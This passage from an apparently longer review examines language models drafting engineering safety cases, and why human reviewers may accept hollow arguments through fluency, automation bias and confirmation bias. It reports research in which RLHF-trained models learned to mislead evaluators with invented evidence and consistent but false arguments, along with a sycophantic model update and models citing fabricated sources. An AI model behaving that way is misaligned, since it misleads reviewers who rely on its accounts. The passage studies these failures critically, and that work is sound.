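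The ACAS Xu template helps to explain this. The case argues for security, and the template includes claims such as "{System} architecture is protected against identified security threats", followed by an assumption that all relevant threats have been identified. Much of the template can be completed by replacing the braces with a name. The expert's version left part of it unfilled, so Odu and colleagues completed it by changing "System" to "ACAS Xu" in four elements. They acknowledge that the models may also have seen the published case in training, though the score of 0.23 with the name alone suggests that GPT-4o could not simply recall it.

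A similar template for the drone might contain the line "{System} has enough charge to complete its mission under all identified conditions". Filling in "the survey drone" produces a grammatical and relevant claim, but the author would write the same claim for a drone that runs out of charge in mid-air after 14 minutes.

Two of the researchers rated the 40 cases from the set-up that had scored best overall, again from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o's cases averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.05. For GPT-4o, both raters scored ACAS Xu best, at an average of 2, and the infusion pump worst, at 3.8 and 3.2. ACAS Xu's case also depended least on knowledge of the system itself. But the pump's template was harder, with 21 blanks against 10, and four systems are too few to establish a pattern.

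Templates also hide the signs that would have warned a reviewer. When given only a system's name, the models wrote visibly poor cases. In one, GPT-4o used six different abbreviations for evidence, and other cases contained element types that don't exist in GSN. A template supplies the layout, which makes these faults less likely even when the author has no evidence.

For the underwater robot, GPT-4o filled in parts of the argument that the expert had left visibly unfinished. The expert's case had 24 elements, with two branches marked as undeveloped. GPT-4o's version had 42, partly because it developed those two branches. GPT-4 Turbo, given the same prompt, wrote only 18. Odu and colleagues attribute the differences to ambiguity in the template about how many branches to create. They did not report whether GPT-4o had real evidence for the extra material, so this doesn't prove that it invented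 any.

### Baidu Apollo

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for part of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. That part predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They followed an established method for systems that use machine learning, producing sixteen artefacts and a case of 38 elements, five of them evidence circles. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate the case five times with each of two prompts.

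The generated cases had an average similarity to the hand-made case of 0.82 when the prompt contained the template, a worked example, an explanation of GSN and the artefacts from the manual work. The average was 0.21 when the prompt was a short request for a safety case. Because the prompts differed in all these ways at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of the artefacts from that of the template. Odu and colleagues scored the generated cases only by similarity and left a manual assessment for future work.

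The case they wrote by hand also has gaps. The method calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, which records what goes wrong when the component operates. They had no access to driving or simulation data, so they assumed that nobody had detected any errors and left the log out of the argument. They describe the integration test results as "indicating satisfactory system safety" but give no figures. They also require the component to predict positions with an average error of no more than one millimetre, but report no measurement of that error.

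The researchers state the assumption openly and say that Baidu's engineers have not reviewed the hand-made case. The problem is using that case as the standard for a model, because a model that reproduced it word for word would get a perfect score while asserting, without evidence, that the tests went well. The two authors who reviewed the case gave it an average of 1.28 on nine criteria, where 1 is the best. Most of those criteria, such as clarity, ambiguity and well-formedness, concern how the argument reads.

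### Links between claims and evidence

An argument needs sensible elements, but each claim also has to connect to the evidence that supports it. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined these connections in 217 cases that GPT models had generated for the 2023 and 2024 studies. They matched each element in a human-written case with the most similar one in the generated case, then compared the links between the matched elements. The generated cases contained a match for 99 per cent of the human elements in the 2023 set and 75 per cent in the 2024 set. The links agreed much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50, where 1 would mean that every link was the same.

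Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the models capture content more reliably than structure, but their figures support this only weakly. The data contained the text of the elements but not the links between them, so they had GPT-4o infer the links afterwards. The low structure scores may therefore reflect GPT-4o's guesses rather than the original cases. The high content matching rates are doubtful too. The published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, and the average similarity was only 0.04 in one set and 0.11 in the other. In the 2023 set, the generated cases were longer than the human ones, so nearly every human element could be matched to a generated one regardless of content.

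They also trained software to tell generated cases from human-written ones, and the best versions were right about 97 per cent of the time. But 61 of the 72 test cases were generated, so a program that always answered "generated" would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Most of the human-written cases came from a single drone project with its own layout, which the software may have learned to recognise. Even a reliable detector would only show whether a model wrote a case, and people write hollow cases too.

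### How often it happens

The 2023, 2024 and 2025 studies don't measure how often models invent evidence, because none of their scores depends on whether an artefact exists. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026), which proposes a system for producing certification arguments, calls it "a common failure mode" for models to cite unauthoritative or fabricated sources. Engineers would expect this from the way models work, but "common" could mean one citation in five or one in a hundred.

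In the wildfire-monitor study, 13.8 per cent of evidence entries had no artefact. This is the closest figure to a rate of hollow arguments, but it counts only visible gaps.

A proper count would require someone to look for and open the artefact behind each evidence item in a generated case, compare it with what the model wrote, and check that it applies to the system in question. They would have to record the five defects separately, because they need different repairs. They would also have to compare the results with cases that people wrote for similar systems, since engineers also leave empty boxes and cite old reports.

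Researchers usually can't do this for a full-size industrial case. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) explains that companies rarely release complete safety cases, because these could reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers. Writing one for research is slow, and she cites a project on automatic emergency braking for pedestrians that took about two years. The experiments therefore use fragments with a few dozen elements, small enough for one person to check every circle in a day. A case with hundreds of supporting documents gives a model many more chances to make mistakes and leaves a reviewer much less time to check each document.

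Newer models may well invent fewer reports, especially when they can search the project's files. A larger share of the remaining defects will then be misreported results and files for the wrong drone, which take longer to find than a missing report.

Rarer defects are also harder to find by spot checks. Suppose a safety case cites 400 documents and a reviewer opens 20 of them at random. If 40 of the citations are faulty, the reviewer has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will then presumably distrust the rest. If a better model reduces the number of faulty citations to 4, the chance falls to 19 per cent. The safety case is much better, but about four times in five the reviewer will find nothing wrong and all four faults will remain, one of which could be in the calibration record for the drone's battery monitor.

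## Why reviewers accept them: polished form and automation bias

A reviewer may accept a hollow argument about a drone's battery because it reads well. Smooth prose and a tidy diagram can make a claim seem true, whoever wrote it. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a text "fluency." A reviewer may also know that a computer produced the argument and assume the computer has checked it. Psychologists call the habit of relying too much on a machine's output "automation bias."

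A language model's draft can benefit from both polished prose and automation bias, so the two are easy to confuse. An experiment could separate them by giving four groups of reviewers the same battery safety case, which cites a flight-test report that does not exist. Two groups would read it in smooth prose and two in clumsy prose. Within each pair, one group would be told that an engineer wrote it and the other that a model did.

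| | Reviewer believes an engineer wrote it | Reviewer believes a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy text | Neither effect | Automation bias |
| Smooth text | Fluency | Both, unless the reviewer distrusts machine text |

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with safety cases, so the evidence for each cause comes from separate research, most of it outside engineering.

Polished form and automation bias also tend to affect different people. A model's draft normally reaches a regulator under a human signature, and the regulator's reviewer may not know that a model was involved. In that case, fluent writing can sway the reviewer but automation bias can't. The engineer who accepted the draft knew a model wrote it, so either effect could have led them to sign it.

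### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and others in colours that were hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if they were guessing, and the easy ones true significantly more often. The colour of the letters is unrelated to whether a statement is true, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have affected people's judgments.

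The usual explanation is that people mistake the ease of taking in a statement for a sign that it is true. In everyday life the mistake is often harmless, because familiar statements are easy to take in and many of them are true. It does harm when the ease comes from something else, such as the colour of the ink or the fluent prose of a model trained on millions of well-edited documents.

Wording has a similar effect. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately various sayings described human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. The gap narrowed when the researchers told people to judge a saying's meaning separately from its sound.

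Knowing the subject doesn't fully protect reviewers from being swayed by repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repeating a false statement made people more inclined to believe it, even when they knew the right answer. A generated safety case may say in its summary, top claim, a subclaim and conclusion that the battery's endurance is adequate. Each repetition makes the next one easier to read, though all four statements rest on the same missing report.

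These experiments found modest effects, and they tested single sentences on participants who had nothing at stake and no way to check. An engineer with the flight log open is in a much better position than a participant guessing about Chile. But a reviewer of a 500-page case will read most of its sentences without opening the evidence, in conditions not so different from those of the experiments.

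The closest evidence that fluency affects how reviewers judge safety cases comes from the 2023 study in which assessors rated GPT-4's cases as equally reasonable whether or not GPT-4 had received any facts about the system. This result is consistent with assessors responding partly to form, but it doesn't prove that they were, because the study didn't include the same content in clumsy prose for comparison.

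### When presentation stops being a problem

Safety engineers have long worried about presentation, but mostly about bad presentation. Yu and colleagues extend SCSC's warning about buried arguments, saying that having to search for the argument may lead reviewers to do superficial rounds of review that neglect its structure and content. A hard-to-follow case can therefore pass review because the reviewers ran out of time or patience before they reached the evidence.

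GSN was meant to make the argument visible, and a language model can now do the same with very little human effort. A well-presented draft improves the review, even if a model wrote it, when reviewers use the time they save to check the calibration record and the flight-test report. But reviewers who are used to finding problems in the presentation may find none and conclude that the case is sound.

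The rounds of comments on presentation could also expose gaps in the evidence. An engineer who had to explain an unclear paragraph about endurance had to go back to the test, and might then have discovered that the flights took place only on warm days. A reviewer has no reason to ask for an explanation of a paragraph that is already clear.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a finding that programmers who review code with AI help report more minor issues but no more serious ones. They suggest that the help draws attention towards the easier problems. The AI assisted the reviewers and had not necessarily written the code, so the finding supports the general worry about where reviewers' attention goes but doesn't show that polished text misdirects it.

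### Whether diagrams help readers find flaws

A safety case diagram could help a reviewer see a missing branch, or it could make an argument seem more rigorous than it is. No known experiment has given reviewers the same faulty safety argument as a GSN diagram and as prose and counted the flaws that each group found. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, used an experiment to address a related question, whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument. That question is about the person who writes the case, and a notation could improve a writer's thinking without making a reader more critical.

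Reviewers need to understand an argument before they can criticise it, and experiments with other technical documents have measured understanding. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. Studies of process diagrams have found benefits for some tasks and for readers trained in the notation, but little or none otherwise. These results may not apply to GSN, because its boxes contain whole sentences rather than icons. They suggest, though, that diagrams aren't always easier to understand than text, and that a reviewer with no GSN training may gain little from one.

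A diagram can also make two readers think that they agree when they don't. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon examines the GSN element that links a short phrase in an argument to details recorded elsewhere. He finds that the definitions of this element allow several interpretations, so a reader's confidence in the main claim might be misplaced. In the drone's case, the context box describes the mission as a 20-minute survey flight with a camera. Two reviewers could find this equally clear and still interpret it differently. One might take it as a limit on the claim, which then doesn't cover longer flights. The other might take it as a statement that the operator will only ever fly for 20 minutes, which would need supporting evidence.

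### Training on approval

Language models write convincingly partly because developers train them on people's approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF therefore rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one when evaluators can't tell them apart.

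In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct. The researchers knew the right answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

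The models had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting or inventing supporting evidence and by making consistent but untrue arguments. Their faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The programs also became harder to read, so the training rewarded whatever got past the evaluators, not fluency as such. In a safety case, an impressive list of report numbers could get past reviewers as easily as a well-written paragraph.

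This kind of training makes approval less informative. Suppose evaluators accept 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept by 24 points, to 64 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.25. The evaluators may be as careful as before, and they could not detect the change from the task alone.

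In a 2025 LessWrong post, Micah Carroll and colleagues challenged this result after reviewing the code. They reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and when they corrected them in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the effect. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how far ordinary training leads models to act on it. The 24-point figure should not carry much weight until somebody reproduces it.

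In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. It later said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This example involved flattery rather than false technical argument.

A developer can produce the same effect without training anything. Suppose a company generates 20 versions of the drone's safety case, has its own reviewers comment on them, and submits the one with the fewest comments. If the reviewers opened the flight-test report each time, the company has probably chosen the best-supported version. If they read only the safety case, it has chosen the version with the fewest problems visible in the text, and the regulator's reviewer will read it in much the same way.

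### Trusting the machine

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission as following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. In a review of the drone's case, a reviewer might make an error of commission by passing a draft's claim that the calibration record confirms the monitor's accuracy, despite having the record, which gives another drone's serial number. A reviewer might make an error of omission by not raising cold weather because it's missing from a model's list of doubts about the battery, even though they know about lithium batteries and would have thought of the cold if they had started from a blank page.

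In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had student volunteers do a simulated flight task that involved watching instruments. Some had a computerised aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, volunteers with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, volunteers followed the recommendation 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it.

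The volunteers with the aid had the same instruments as the others plus an extra source of information, but they did worse on those events because they looked at the instruments less, or believed them less. This matters for any review process that gives people a machine's findings along with the documents, on the assumption that the extra information cannot hurt.

Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacency is insufficient monitoring, where the person stops checking the machine because it is usually right and there is other work to do. Automation bias affects the decision itself, when the person accepts the machine's answer in place of their own judgement. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes the work of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained both in terms of how people allocate limited attention, and found that people are especially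 likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental load. A reviewer who never opens the calibration record because the last thirty were fine is complacent. A reviewer who opens it, sees the wrong serial number and assumes the system had a reason is showing automation bias in the narrower sense. Requiring reviewers to open every document would help against complacency, but might do little for a reviewer who sees the error and still defers to the system.

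Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) selected 74 of 13,821 papers for *Automation Bias*, a systematic review that focused on health care. They pooled the few studies that allowed it and found that incorrect advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent). If clinicians would be wrong in 20 cases out of 100 without the aid, bad advice would make them wrong in about 25. They also found that clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after consulting an aid. The aids still improved performance overall in most studies.

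The 26 per cent increase is much smaller than the effects in the flight simulator, but the gap is hard to interpret because Skitka and her colleagues tested students on one simulated task, while Goddard and her colleagues combined studies of different clinical decisions. The review also found that workload, time pressure and complex tasks could increase people's reliance on the machine, and that training and accountability could reduce it.

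### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Older decision aids mostly displayed a warning or a category, whereas a language model gives its advice in paragraphs, with reasons. In 2025 and 2026, medical researchers began giving professionals deliberately corrupted versions of such advice to test the effect.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

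Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

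Everyone in the trial had access to advice, so it compared bad advice with good advice and didn't test whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. For three of the cases, the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, which suggests that some doctors missed errors without the warnings. The trial had no group with error-free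 advice, so it doesn't measure how much the errors lowered scores.

Radiology has produced sharper and more contradictory results on expertise. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in some cases. Each trainee saw a randomly chosen version of each case. The ten junior trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was right, and in 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. The ten advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. The juniors' accuracy fell further when the patient had cancer, from 92 to 48 per cent.

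Experience was far less protective in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

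| Experiment | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

One likely reason for the difference is that Dratsch and his colleagues first let the radiologists build up trust with ten correct suggestions, while the advanced trainees in the 2026 experiment had no such introduction. The wrong estimates in the 2026 experiment were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points, and the advanced trainees noticed. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, against 3 among the juniors. The experiment was small, and its cases were written reports, so it didn't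 test whether anyone could read an image.

A safety case reviewer is more like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Most citations in a draft from a good model are correct, and the reviewer may check a few dozen before reaching the one that refers to a different drone. By then, the reviewer has good reason to place some trust in the draft.

### Citations and explanations

Readers may be less likely to accept a model's wrong answers if it cites sources they can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the answer of a model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether its cited sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

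The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. But in 48 decisions, the doctor had started out right while the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the model in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported it.

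Three doctors judged the citations for 192 questions, and the researchers took the majority view. The published percentages imply that the majority saw support for the model's answer on 143 of the 168 questions it got right and 11 of the 24 it got wrong. A supporting citation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the model's answer being right, roughly the same as the two successful test flights reported in the drone's candid safety case. That is real evidence and a good reason for doctors to recheck their own answers, but in 15 of 23 decisions they treated it as a reason to abandon a correct one.

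The researchers didn't randomize which citations would look supportive. Doctors who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support in the sources, and some questions may have been harder. The comparison also rests on only 23 and 25 decisions. The experiment shows that doctors were much more likely to give way when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to fit, but not that the citation changed their minds.

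Explanations have a mixed record too. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not cancel the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), however, summarises research on human decisions which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone.

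An argument in a safety case is itself an explanation, and some of its claims are easier to check than others. A reviewer with the report at hand can check "The shortest of ten flights lasted 31 minutes" in a minute, but checking "The hazard analysis is complete" would take weeks. A reviewer who could check it faster would have little need for the safety case.

### Reviewers who resist

People don't always defer to machines, even when the machines are right. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A doctor who had accepted everything GPT-4 produced might have scored higher.

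*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports both over-reliance and distrust. With a reasoning model that did not use tools, physicians trusted 27.4 per cent of incorrect outputs and distrusted 52.9 per cent of correct ones. In 49 of the 50 cases where they rejected a tool-using model's reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts, they then declined to rank its final output first. This fits a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than a person. A regulator who finds one invented test report in a drone's safety case may well check the rest line by line.

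Some measurements of automation bias in practice are very low. In a randomised trial of an AI model that helps pathologists read lung samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6 per cent. But the prediction was wrong in just 120 readings, so pathologists had few chances to follow bad advice. The paper counts 12 readings in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error. If all 12 are among the 120, as one would expect, pathologists followed about one in ten wrong predictions. A low overall rate of harm can therefore result from a good model as well as from vigilant readers, and only the rate per wrong prediction measures vigilance. One in ten is still far better than the results from the mammogram experiment.

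*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary medical practice. Software did no better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text. But doctors can adopt a conclusion and write it in their own words, and the trial didn't plant errors to test whether they would accept wrong conclusions.

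People's reports of their own caution are a poor guide to how much they rely on a model. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that engineers at every level of experience reported being careful about using a model's output without reviewing it. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, though senior engineers did so noticeably less. An engineer can be sincere about reviewing everything and still begin each review from the model's output.

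Accountability appears to reduce automation bias. In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note growing evidence of automation bias with generative AI, and list greater human accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed based on other kinds of automation. Safety engineers are more directly accountable for their decisions than most people in these experiments were, and in some industries they can go to prison for serious mistakes.

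### How far this carries over to safety cases

No known experiment has measured automation bias in people reviewing safety cases. Safety engineering researchers have mostly raised the concern without testing it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses language models to help find hazards in machine learning systems. It warns of over-reliance, and adds that developers without safety training might do a more superficial analysis when a model guides them.

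Safety case review is probably more vulnerable to automation bias than diagnosis is. The doctors in the trials could read the patient's symptoms and form their own opinion before or alongside seeing the machine's answer. In the dermatology experiment they had to commit to an answer first, and they still gave up a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. A safety case reviewer usually has no estimate of their own for the drone's endurance. They know about the drone mainly from the document, so they have less to check a wrong statement against.

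Safety cases also take longer to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as a machine's output becomes harder to confirm independently. A doctor can look up a drug dose in seconds, but a safety case may rest on hundreds of documents, some of which the reviewer has to request.

In other ways, reviewers are better placed than the people in these trials. A doctor in the Pakistani trial had about 12 minutes per case, while a regulator may have months, a team of specialists and the authority to demand the original test data. Fluency effects and complacency should weaken when a reviewer has time to check the evidence. In several of the trials, up to half of the advice was wrong, which is more than would be expected in a good model's draft. Frequent errors give readers more chances to slip, but also more reason to be suspicious.

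A figure such as 14 points from a medical trial therefore shouldn't be applied to nuclear or aviation reviewers. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since it has appeared in students, doctors and radiologists, with simple warnings and with written advice, and nothing about safety engineers suggests that they are immune. Nobody knows how large the effect is for them, or how much of it would disappear under a regulator's working conditions.

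Language models can also be misled when they replace human reviewers. Liu and Gao asked eleven configurations of language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and supplied notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely said that the code contained a safety check, and others falsely said that a check was missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, because a model told that a check was missing tended to look for it and find it. A hollow safety argument consists almost entirely of false or empty assurances, the kind of claim these models were least likely to check.

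The medical trials also concentrate on errors of commission, because researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. Omissions may matter more in safety cases. If a model leaves out how cold affects the drone's battery, a reviewer could check every sentence it wrote about the battery, find them all true, and still approve a drone that will fail in cold weather.

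## Confirmation bias toward the conclusion that a system is safe

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for a conclusion one already holds, which for the author of a safety case is usually that the system is safe. It can affect the author before the case is written, whereas fluency and automation bias affect people who read it.

In the classic 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set followed the rule. A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8, 10, 12 fitted both rules, and the result had a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six students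 named the right rule at their first attempt.

### Leveson's argument

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe. Her objection follows from that definition:

1. A safety case starts from its conclusion, because the author's task is to argue that the system is safe.
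2. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour, and tend to read doubtful evidence the same way.
3. Some favourable evidence nearly always exists, even for an unsafe system.
4. An honest author can therefore write a persuasive case for an unsafe system, and the hazards that would have contradicted it stay out of the document.

The third step is easy to underrate. Suppose a drone with a good battery outlasts its mission in 11 of 12 test flights, and a drone with a poor battery does so in 7 of 12. An author looking for support can pick three successful flights by either drone and write that "flights on three separate days all outlasted the mission". The sentence is true of both drones, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, although the full records would have shown the difference between them.

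The fourth step also depends on the reviewer failing to notice. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that the regulator falls into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence and stops acting as an adversary. In the same thread, *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the US aviation regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but it assumes that they don't. The Boeing 787's battery went through civil certification with a safety assessment that proved far too optimistic.

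Leveson (2014) prefers regulators to prescribe what developers must do. She argues that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses what to show the regulator or leaves out negative evidence. A rule requiring ten flights at −10 °C would stop someone writing a drone's safety argument from reporting only warm days. But an engineer could still blame a short flight on the pilot and repeat it, and the rule would not cover a hazard that its writers had missed.

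### Which objections the defenders accept

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias. He worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator, so he has a stake in them. He says this bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on a regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case, and he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. He also argues that showing a system is safe by following rules is just as hard as showing it with a safety case, because the rules amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

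Wilkinson rejects Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. He says she gave no source and the published North Sea figures do not support it. He concedes that the opposite is hard to prove, because major accidents are rare and depend on many things besides safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three engineers at the University of York, sort the objections in much the same way in *Safety Cases*. They regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible, but dismiss criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Researchers have recommended since the 1990s that the case should grow along with the design. The three engineers also admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, consisting largely of interviews, literature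 reviews and what they call detailed anecdotes. They want studies of whether the money and effort would achieve more if spent on another safety activity.

In his later paper on compelling safety cases, Hawkins accepts that companies sometimes leave the safety case until the end, but says this makes confirmation bias worse by increasing the pressure to show that the system is safe. If an engineer finds that the drone's battery monitor is inaccurate while the drone is still being designed, the company changes a component, but if the engineer finds out after 500 drones have been sold, the company faces a recall.

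Hawkins disputes Leveson's first step, arguing that an author who writes "the infusion pump is adequately safe" at the top of the diagram is proposing a claim to test rather than assuming it is true. This is only a change of attitude unless the author then tests the claim. His method requires the author to stop after adding each level of the argument and look for reasons it might fail. The author then responds to each reason by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding an argument for confidence in a doubtful item, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or arranging to monitor for the problem in use.

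Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose list of hazards contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. An author who only had to support the claim could cover those three and stop. Hawkins looks for challenges, so he asks whether the list is complete and points to earlier pumps whose materials caused allergic reactions. This adds a fourth hazard to the list, which the argument then covers with a fourth claim.

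Hawkins recommends recording these challenges and their answers as good practice but doesn't require it. He says the author could technically remove a challenge after dealing with it, though he sees great value in keeping the history so that readers know somebody looked for counter-evidence. Requiring the record would be safer, because without it a reader can't distinguish an author who searched for counter-evidence and dealt with it from one who never searched. Even with the record, authors are still challenging their own work, so the method also includes independent review. Hawkins has demonstrated the method only on the simplified pump and says other people still need to test it on complex systems.

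An author who starts from a favourable conclusion does not always end up supporting it. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the mailing list, had set out to argue that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, so the contributor had good reason to expect the evidence to support the claim. The evidence instead indicated that the train was safer with the release removed or disabled, and the contributor could not make the case. One such account can't show how often this happens, and authors who overlooked contrary evidence would not know to report it. Hobbs, whose experiment looked at notation, is much more pessimistic, reporting that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case untainted by confirmation bias.

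### Nimrod XV230

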